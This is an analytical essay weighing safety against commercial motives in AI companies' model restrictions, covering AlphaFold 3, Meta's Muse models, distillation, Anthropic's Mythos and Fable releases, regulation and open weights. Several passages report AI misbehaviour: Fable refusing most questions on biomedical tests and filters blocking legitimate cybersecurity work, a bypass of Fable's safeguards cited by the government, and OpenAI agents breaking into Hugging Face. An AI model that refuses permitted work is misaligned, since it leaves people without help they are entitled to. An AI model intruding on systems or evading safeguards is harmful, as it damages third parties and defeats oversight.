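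DeepMind and Nature explained the restriction on AlphaFold 3 differently. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, said the company wanted scientists to benefit while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (Johnson, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, 2024). Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs many factors when it decides whether to require code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024).

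DeepMind's own statements gave little support to the biosecurity explanation. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added risk. Johnson found no statement in which DeepMind cited biosecurity as its reason. He also points out that DeepMind acted differently when it did have such a concern. In 2023 it published the code for AlphaMissense, a model that helps scientists study rare genetic diseases, but withheld other parts to prevent unsafe uses.

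The website's limits also fit the commercial reason. By blocking new small molecules, DeepMind kept outsiders from the use that mattered most to Isomorphic, which was already working with drug companies. The same limit might have hindered someone who wanted to design a poison, but Kohli did not mention this.

After more than 500 people signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

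| | Website, May 2024 | Download, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Anyone, for non-commercial work | Code: anyone, for non-commercial work. Weights: academics, on request |
| Number of predictions | 10 a day, later 20 | As many as the user's computers can run |
| Small molecules | A fixed list | A wider range |
| Commercial use | Banned | Banned |

Under the terms of Google DeepMind's access form for the AlphaFold 3 weights, scientists may share the weights only within their own organisation and may not use them in research for a company. They may publish the model's predictions, but may not use those predictions to train a similar model.

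DeepMind's choice of what to release and what to keep back is better evidence of its reasons than the delay. It relaxed the limits for universities but kept the ban on commercial use. That distinction makes sense if DeepMind wanted to protect Isomorphic from competitors, but it would be odd if the concern were biological weapons, because a drug company is no more likely than a university to build one.

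The restriction delayed science by some months, but outsiders could still test parts of the model. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson used the website to evaluate the model in a 2024 round of the field's main prediction contest. GEN reported that Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University had meanwhile begun to rebuild the model from the pseudocode. He had already helped make OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other scientists can retrain. Scientists could also retrain an independent copy of AlphaFold 3, and DeepMind's terms would not apply to it.

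Nature defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in a journal, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. AlQuraishi answered that Nature was holding academics to a higher standard than companies and might lower standards for everyone.

Nature's argument has some force, because a company that dislikes a journal's conditions can choose not to publish. Isomorphic has since announced an even more powerful model and shared it with no one outside the company. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, scientists who build open tools have to guess how to match it. But the protest over AlphaFold 3 succeeded partly because DeepMind wanted scientists' approval, and a journal that waives its code requirement loses some of the leverage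 that this gives it.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued both for opening models and for keeping some closed. It began publishing its Llama language models in 2023, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "necessary for a positive AI future". He said that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would let people use the technology more safely. His business reason was that Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue "like it does for closed providers", as Nolan quotes him.

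In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He had said on a podcast in 2024 that opening a model might be unsafe if its abilities changed significantly, so the 2025 statement was less of a reversal than it looked. He was not describing a danger that Meta had found in Llama in either case.

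In April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. By then, Llama had done only moderately well with users and on independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include open models.

Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. It designed the Glimmer models to run on a laptop. Meta also announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and urging Washington to remove obstacles for American open models so that they could beat Chinese ones.

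Some of this fits a policy based on risk, since a company worried about danger might open a small model and keep a large one closed. The plan to open Spark 1.2 is harder to explain that way. If Spark was too dangerous to open in April, Meta needs to explain why a newer version would be safe to open a few months later. It might have a good explanation. For example, Chinese open models were getting close to the best American ones, so publishing Spark 1.2 would add less risk than publishing Spark would have in April. But Zuckerberg's argument in August was mainly about competition and the concentration of power.

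Meta's business position explains the changes more easily. Meta gave up little revenue by giving Llama away. It then spent heavily on Superintelligence Labs, which gave it more to protect. When its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, openness offered a way to stand out, and Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum. A company also loses fewer sales by publishing a closed model if that model is behind its rivals'. Safety may still have played a part in Meta's decisions, but a published risk assessment for Spark and Spark 1.2 would be much better evidence of that than Zuckerberg's essays.

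### Distillation

A company that keeps its model's weights private can still lose part of their value through the answers it sells. A rival can distil the model by training its own on those answers, which avoids much of the expensive work of working out how to make a model answer well. Meta used distillation on its own models when it trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark.

In the earlier example, the developer had to charge $7 a unit because it had spent $500 million on training. Suppose a rival buys two million units of answers for $14 million and spends another $36 million on training a model to imitate them. If it can sell as many units as the developer, it breaks even at $2.50 a unit. The copy will probably be worse than the original in some ways, but at that price many customers may not mind.

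OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property, according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025). Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the questions someone asks a model in order to train another on its answers can look like those of any busy customer. OpenAI and its competitors are also open to a similar charge, since they trained their own models on text that other people wrote, often without asking them.

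Developers can respond to distillation by banning it in their terms, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or filtering suspicious requests, as Anthropic did with Fable. They can also sell to fewer customers. A short list of vetted organisations, like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, includes fewer potential copiers and makes unusual traffic easier to notice. Vetted access can protect a company's investment even if the company adopted it purely for safety.

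Distillation also raises safety concerns, because a copy does not inherit the developer's filters and whoever makes it can publish its weights. Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to block distillation, so blocking it is not evidence for either motive over the other.

The wording of a restriction can suggest its motive. A company concerned about danger would mainly want to stop people from copying dangerous abilities, while one concerned about competition would want to stop them from building a rival product. Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 fit the competitive motive, since they ban using its predictions to train any similar model, whatever its purpose. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover DeepMind's model for analysing DNA, go further and prohibit using the model's output to train any machine-learning model unless the terms expressly permit it.

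### Whether Anthropic had enough chips for Mythos

A shortage of compute, the chips and computing time needed to run a model, might explain why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations in April 2026. OpenAI had openly given this reason for the slow release of GPT-4.5, and Mythos Preview was expensive too. Protecting revenue does not easily explain the limit, because many other organisations would have paid for the model.

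Anthropic wanted to give more companies access. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American government opposed the plan because Anthropic lacked compute. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

Anthropic had an interest in denying that it was short of chips, since a shortage would have made its safety reason look like an excuse. But the denial may well have been true of its plan to admit more organisations. A company can have enough chips for another 150 customers but far too few for a general release, so the denial leaves open whether Anthropic could have served the public in April.

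A chip shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic chose customers by how many people their software protects. A company short of chips can raise prices, set quotas or serve its best-paying subscribers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A shortage also would not explain the filters on Fable 5 in June, which annoyed paying customers and drove some to look for alternatives. Anthropic evidently thought a model of this class needed safeguards even when the company had enough chips to sell one to the public.

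Quite possibly, Anthropic had neither adequate safeguards nor enough chips in April, and either lack alone would have prevented a general release. In that case, evidence of a chip shortage would not refute the safety reason, because Anthropic would have withheld the model even with plenty of chips. But it would mean that the public was also waiting for more chips, which Anthropic had not mentioned, and that better safeguards alone would not have ended the wait.

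The release of Fable 5 doesn't show whether Anthropic had limited access because it feared misuse or because it lacked chips, since by June it had both new safeguards and enough capacity to sell the model. Anthropic's internal forecasts of demand and capacity from April would be much more informative, as would its treatment of applicants who posed little danger. If it turned away a trusted hospital that only wanted to search its own systems for flaws, a shortage of chips would be a more likely explanation than fear of misuse.

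## The charge that safety is a cover for profit

An unmentioned shortage of chips would be a fairly minor concealment. Many of Anthropic's critics suspect a bigger one, that the company talks about safety because doing so makes money. Their charge combines four claims, and a critic can hold any one of them without the rest:

- Warnings of danger advertise the model.
- Scarcity supports a high price and favours large customers.
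- Limits on what people may do with a model hold back rivals.
- Public alarm leads to rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't.

For each claim, the critic has to show that the effect is real, that the company gains more from it than it loses, and that the company acted for that gain. The effect is usually the easiest to show, and critics who have shown it often assume the motive.

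### Warnings as advertising

When a company says its model is too dangerous to sell, buyers may conclude the model is very good. Small (2026) reported in Entrepreneur that within three days of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics were calling Anthropic's warnings a marketing ploy. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026), by contrast, welcomed the restricted release as a sign that AI companies had begun to act as if their products might be dangerous.

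The charge that safety is a cover for profit is most damaging if Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview can do. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argues that the model's abilities were not new. He cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the software flaws that researchers gave it. He acknowledges that those flaws were already known, whereas Mythos Preview could find new ones, but he points to Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 as evidence that this ability was not new either.

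He may be right that Mythos Preview could do nothing new in kind, but Anthropic's warning was about how skilled the model was. The AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, found that it clearly improved on earlier models in simulated attacks. Two years before, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. Some of the more frightening reports went beyond this evidence. Small wrote that the model could exploit power grids and hospitals, but the Institute's first tests did not show this.

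These tests make it hard to call the warning a fabrication, but a true warning can still be good advertising. To show that the warning was profitable, a critic also has to account for the people it frightened off. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports a complaint by the investor Gavin Baker that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI, which had increased opposition to new data centres. If Baker is right, the same warnings impress business buyers and alarm voters, and may on balance hurt a company that needs data centres.

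In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei replied that people distrust AI companies for reasons that go back decades. He thought the fairest criticism was that the companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. His reply answers Baker but doesn't address whether the warnings attract customers.

### Scarcity and large customers

A company might also limit access to a model so that it can charge more. This works only if the higher price makes up for the lost sales. Suppose a developer earns $50 million by selling a model to 50 organisations at $1 million each. If 1,000 organisations would have paid $100,000 each, a general release would have earned $100 million. The restriction would earn more only if the 50 organisations paid over $2 million each. A developer that only wanted a high price could also charge one without vetting anybody.

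Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit this charge very well. It offered the first users of Mythos Preview up to $100 million in credits, and two months later it put Fable 5 on general sale. Its prices didn't depend on scarcity either. In late July, when any business could buy Fable, customers were still paying premium prices despite their complaints about cost and restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

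The claim that restriction favours large customers has more support. Amazon, Google, Apple and Nvidia were among the first to get Mythos Preview. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, points out in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Amazon also invests in Anthropic and is one of the main companies running its models for customers. Early access gives a partner time to build its work around a model, which makes it harder to leave later. But Anthropic said it chose partners whose software many people rely on, and that rule would favour large companies and disadvantage small ones whatever the motive.

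### Limits that hold back rivals

Thompson wrote his essay in June 2026, a few days after the US directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. He sympathised with people who called Anthropic's warnings scare-mongering, but he found Fable extremely impressive and could accept that the cautious release was justified. He was more interested in what the company stood to gain.

Thompson's argument starts with the developers' finances. Anthropic and OpenAI had together lost tens of billions of dollars on models that other companies soon copied through distillation. If customers come to treat models as interchangeable, Thompson expects most of the profit to go to whoever deals directly with the user. Today that is often a software company that buys access to a model and builds a product on it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to replace those companies' products with its own. Thompson predicted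 that it would offer more of its models' abilities through its own products, restrict the API, and give safety as the reason.

Claude Security, the code scanner through which unvetted businesses can use Mythos, fits his prediction. Limiting them to a scanner has a plausible safety reason, but it also gives Anthropic an advantage over other makers of scanners. If Anthropic let those competitors offer Mythos under the same restrictions, the commercial explanation would be much less convincing.

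Thompson didn't blame Anthropic for refusing to help its competitors, but he inferred from Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build the most advanced models, and so wants the final say over AI in general. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because a company can decline to help its rivals without wanting to stop them, and Anthropic had given a safety reason for the limits.

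Baker made a similar accusation on weaker evidence, which was what unnamed people remembered of a conversation. He said people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks later noted that Amodei had not addressed it himself.

### Thirty days of customers' data

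Before June 2026, some business customers had a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, under which it did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It said it would not train models on this data.

Thompson doubted that this would last. Developers increasingly improve their models by having them practise tasks and rewarding success, and he thought records of real work were the most powerful material for such training. He saw developers' desire for these records as a major reason they sell subscriptions so cheaply. By one estimate he cited, a $200 plan bought $8,000 worth of Claude or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic had also taken no step, such as storing the data with a third party, to prevent itself from using it later. Thompson suspected that if customers tolerated the policy, Anthropic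 would eventually train on their data, and he could imagine it citing safety as the reason for that too.

Anthropic said it kept the data because attackers can spread their work over many conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation may look innocent on its own.

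The policy was also unpopular. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company warned in August of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

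OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced that it was testing a system that would let it detect misuse across conversations without seeing them. Customers could keep the data on their own machines, or let OpenAI store it encrypted while they held the keys. OpenAI would receive only a narrow warning signal.

About two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar system. Customers could store the data in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software would scan it, and any warnings would go to the customer's staff. Anthropic denied that it had wanted the data for training, and said it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pushback from businesses.

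Thompson's prediction has not come true so far, and a company that wanted the data for training would have been reluctant to let customers hold it. But Anthropic gave way only after customers had objected and its main rival had offered better terms, so the change is poor evidence of what Anthropic originally wanted.

The temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with the safety reason. Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases from the autumn, and until it was ready, eligible companies could use Fable with no retention. Yet Anthropic had called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. It had also said that some attackers steal business customers' passwords and keys, so the danger remains even when the customer is honest. Anthropic limited the exception to companies' internal use, and may have thought the risk small for a few months. Still, it accepted a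 risk it had described as serious, and the most obvious benefit was keeping its customers.

### Rules that newcomers cannot afford

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that its competitors could not easily meet. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt startups. Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

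Sacks's argument relies on the fact that some costs of regulation are the same for every developer. If a rule cost each developer $5 million a year, a startup with annual revenue of $10 million would lose half of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion by August 2026, according to figures Kahn cites, so it would lose less than 0.01%. Anthropic could gain more than it paid if the rule removed even one serious competitor.

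Anthropic's main reply is that it supports exemptions for small companies. It endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to disclose more about safety but exempts startups. "We don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," Amodei told KQED. In August 2026 he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give smaller ones an advantage.

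The startup in the example would pay nothing under such an exemption. But exemptions don't help a company that is just reaching the frontier, the kind of newcomer Anthropic has most reason to fear. The law also required little of the established companies. Anthropic noted in its endorsement of SB 53 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted similar practices voluntarily.

Sacks later said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He expected models to queue for approval while Chinese developers went ahead. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many regulations. He concedes that big chains find the rules easier to follow, but says the public is still better off with food safety laws. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation ends competition, but a weaker one to Sacks's point about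 queues, because restaurants don't need approval for each new dish.

Alarm has also led to restrictions on Anthropic itself. The government's June 2026 order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, until the Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that Z.ai, a competitor, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the models went offline and cited the order as evidence that people could not rely on American models, and that its shares rose by 33%.

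If Anthropic had been raising the alarm to bring regulation down on its rivals, the plan had gone badly wrong. That doesn't prove there was no plan, because companies often misjudge governments. Thompson asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic answered that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that this order met none of those conditions. That position is consistent, but a company with a product to protect would also take it.

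### The open-weight letter of July 2026

The accusation of protectionism came back in July, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers it accused of distilling American models, and some officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

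Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let a hospital or a small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories accepted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but thought a ban was the wrong response. They wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

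They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked policymakers to address unlawful copying through targeted laws. OpenAI and Google signed the following weekend. The list had reached 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and Anthropic was not on it.

Sacks wrote that Anthropic would not stop "until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said that open weights competed with Anthropic's economic strategy. The Next Web added that Anthropic had its own grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. It also pointed out that the letter's signatories were now using much the same argument Anthropic had used against the June order, which was that restricting one model mostly hurts people who obey the rules if other models have the same ability.

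Amodei responded on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". His two main fears were that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help with either, since the government could act in secret and the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate companies. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

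He also supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared, for example, that someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years.

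A real case gives some support to the signatories' claim about defenders. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, closed American models refused to analyse the attackers' code, so investigators used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. That case involved computer security and does not address Amodei's point about biology. His proposal to settle the matter by testing each model before release is sensible, but it is easier to test what a model can do than how attackers and defenders will use it.

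Amodei adequately answers the accusation that Anthropic was asking for a ban, since his critics gave no example of it doing so. But a milder accusation still stands, because all three of his measures would also help Anthropic. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so controls on chips would slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and action against distillation would protect its investment. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but a company that sells access can respond to a bad result by adding filters on its servers, which a developer that publishes weights cannot do.

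The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep selling closed models. Anthropic could have done the same and avoided several days of criticism. A company that cared only about its business would probably have been tempted to sign, so the refusal fits a real disagreement at least as well as it fits a commercial calculation.

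### Why profit alone proves neither motive

Imagine two companies, one that restricts a model because it fears misuse and another that does so only to make money. If the restriction is profitable, both will impose it, and an outsider who sees it learns nothing about which company is which. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds that the company is sincere, after the restriction = odds before × (chance that a sincere company would impose it ÷ chance that a calculating one would)

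If a sincere company and a calculating one would each impose a profitable restriction nine times out of ten, the restriction gives an observer no evidence about which kind of company imposed it. But if the restriction is expensive, and a sincere company would impose it half the time and a calculating one only a tenth of the time, an observer who started at even odds should now think the company five times as likely to be sincere as calculating. These figures are invented, but they show why proving that a restriction was profitable doesn't show that the company is insincere. A company can also believe in the danger and still be partly motivated by profit.

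Thompson describes a third possibility, that Anthropic sincerely believes it understands the danger better than others do, and that this belief keeps leading it to policies that are good for business. He thinks the company's safety reasons work so well because, to the company, "they aren’t justifications". He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as being for its users' benefit, and was often right.

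The charge is that AI companies believe what serves their interests, which is different from lying. People tend to accept a welcome conclusion on weaker evidence than an unwelcome one. Suppose a company's safety team faces ten decisions in which the evidence is evenly balanced. If the team had nothing to gain, about five would go each way. If nine go in the company's favour, something has biased the team, even though each member was honest and no single decision looks wrong.

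Recruitment can strengthen the effect. In Thompson's account, Anthropic offers researchers the chance to build extremely powerful AI while seeing themselves as the people careful enough to do it. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic deserves this role is less likely to apply.

Self-serving belief is also harder to detect than a lie. Private messages might show that executives were lying, but executives who were fooling themselves would be as sincere in private as in their press releases. The same bias can affect critics. Sacks, Baker and Gurley all invest in technology, and many technology companies would benefit from cheap open models. A financial interest doesn't make the critics wrong about Anthropic or Anthropic wrong about danger.

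### Observations that separate the motives

Restraint that costs a company revenue is the most familiar sign that its caution is sincere. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* discusses "costly signals", promises or actions that someone can't back out of without political, reputational or financial loss. The summary is mainly about governments, but CSET's full report also examines companies that release language models. To be evidence of sincerity, the loss has to be large compared with the benefit of the publicity, because a calculating company might give up some sales to look responsible.

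Criteria stated in advance are useful because a company can't change them later to suit itself without people noticing. People can use them to detect self-serving beliefs as well as lies. But a company can still abandon them. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

If outsiders can examine a company's evidence of danger, they can expose exaggeration and correct honest mistakes. But the evidence has to address the claim that justifies the restriction. Even a long report on a model's abilities would not show that a particular filter needs to be as broad as it is.

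Perhaps the best test for self-serving belief is whether a company applies the same standard when it stands to gain. Anthropic limited Fable's help with building advanced AI because it worried about faster progress, yet according to Willison, the company used Claude to write 80% of its own code. Anthropic would say that its safeguards are better than other developers'. That may be true, but the company would also like to believe it. On the other hand, Amodei signed a petition in July for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, which would constrain Anthropic too, and in November he delayed training its next model.

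A sincere company should also relax a restriction when the risk falls. A calculating company would do so too, because relaxing a restriction usually brings in money, so the timing is more informative. A company that eases a rule after new tests or better filters has a reason based on risk. Anthropic eased its retention rule after a rival made a better offer, and before its own replacement for the rule was ready.

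The table applies these tests to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and to OpenAI's decision not to publish how it built GPT-4.

| Observation | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-4's design, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint that costs revenue | Two months without general sales, though a chip shortage might have prevented them anyway | No obvious cost: secrecy made the model harder to copy |
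| Criteria stated in advance | A condition (adequate safeguards) but no measure of it | None |
| Evidence open to outsiders | A long system card, and tests by the AI Security Institute | No account of which details were dangerous, or why |
| Same standard for the company's own gain | Mixed | OpenAI sold the model while it withheld the methods |
| Relaxation when the risk falls | Wider access after new safeguards, which also brought in sales | No condition for publishing the details |

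The case of GPT-4 does badly on every test, which suggests that competition mattered more than safety. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI said the same. The tests don't rely on his remark, so it is a useful check on the method.

The result for Mythos Preview is better but less clear. Anthropic gave up sales, unless it lacked the chips to serve more customers, and it published a lot that others could examine. *The Deferral Trap* notes that the system card ran to 244 pages for a model the public could not use. The evidence fits real concern about misuse much better than it fits pure marketing. But Anthropic alone judged when its safeguards were adequate, and self-serving belief would be hardest to see in that sort of decision.

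Anthropic's conduct in June shows the difficulty. When the government cited a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. This was a reasonable argument about marginal risk. But Anthropic's customers could have made the same argument against Fable's filters, which also blocked cybersecurity tasks that other public models would do. Anthropic had a possible defence, because an overly broad filter harms users much less than losing the whole model does. It admitted that many users found the filters too broad, and told the government that their complaints showed how strong its safeguards were.

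## What the public loses while access is limited

The public loses something when a company restricts access to a model, whatever the company's motive. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, list the usual complaints: limits on access slow innovation, stop outsiders from checking the models, hold back the benefits and leave a few companies in control. Customers may also pay more, and developers miss lessons they could learn only from wide use. Seger and colleagues still think that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

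How much the public loses depends on what people can use instead. Someone who can't use the newest model can usually use the previous one or a competitor's. The loss is then the difference in value between the withheld model and the best available alternative, which may be far smaller than the value of having AI at all.

### What people would want for giving up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated how much Americans gain from chatbots. In March 2026 they asked roughly 1,900 users whether they would give up all such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

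The average came to $124.50 and the median to about $11. The average is much higher because a minority of users value AI very highly, and 12% refused even $500. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives about $172 billion a year. That may be too low, because the calculation caps each person's value at $500. But the question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they really have to give something up.

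The $172 billion figure compares having every chatbot with having none. It is weak support for faster release because no company's restriction takes away every chatbot. The survey also suggests that the average user can switch tools easily. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, and which tool they used made no significant difference to how much they valued it.

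The average in the same survey was $98 in July 2025. Even if better models caused the whole increase, eight months of progress was worth only about a fifth of what users would lose without any AI. The share may be lower, since people also had more time to find uses for the tools.

### Losing only the best model

The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 gave researchers a rare chance to measure this smaller loss. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable during the three days before the order. For the next 19 days they had to use something else, and most chose Claude Opus 4.8. Fable had scored 80.0% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and Opus had scored 69.2%.

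Hua looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and measured how many of them the projects accepted, or merged, within a week. To allow for anything else that changed that month, Hua compared these programmers with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable:

effect of Fable = average of (merge rate before the suspension, merge rate after it) − merge rate during it, each relative to the other programmers

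Access to Fable raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Hua also followed 1,208 programmers through five ordinary Claude model upgrades. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant either.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure had little room to improve. Before Fable came out, the programmers who went on to use it already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. Hua replies that the share merged within an hour, which started at about 75%, did not rise either. But in a sample Hua checked, the author of the change did the merging 95% of the time, so a merge shows only that the programmer was satisfied, not whether the code was better or took less effort to write.

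Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. Their behaviour after Fable came back fits this. It accounted for only 27% of their pull requests in the next two weeks, down from 82% in its first three days. Some of the early use was probably curiosity, but many programmers do not seem to have missed Fable badly.

Evidence from other kinds of work is similar. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found Fable 5 almost indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and smaller model, on business cases. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, at least over a short period.

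The next best model is much worse at some difficult work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable scored 80.2% on a set of medical questions with images, while the better of two earlier Claude models scored 62.3%. On two other tests, Fable refused most of the questions, and GPT-5 scored higher because it attempted them. The biologists whom Anthropic's filters blocked may therefore have lost a lot. Firms without Claude Mythos Preview may have too, since in Mosk's study the model seemed to add to what firms could do with Opus 4.6.

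Restricting the newest model probably hurts most people only a little but a few people a lot. Unfortunately, those few include people working on security and disease, where developers have the most reason to be careful.

### Prices

Customers pay much less for models whose weights are public. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In the summer of 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less. The open models did about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) puts the price difference between equally capable models at 70–90%, citing this study and one other.

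Competition explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle compared the companies that run open models to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux.

Nagle and Yue's best-known figure is a possible saving of $24.8 billion in 2025. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark. Where they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to about 70% of all spending on OpenRouter, and they applied that share to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market, so the total is very rough.

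But anyone could already use those open models, so the $24.8 billion is not a cost of restriction. Customers passed up the saving, perhaps because they trusted a familiar company or found switching too much trouble. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would pay if those models did not exist, which is closer to the cost of keeping weights private. If those users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year.

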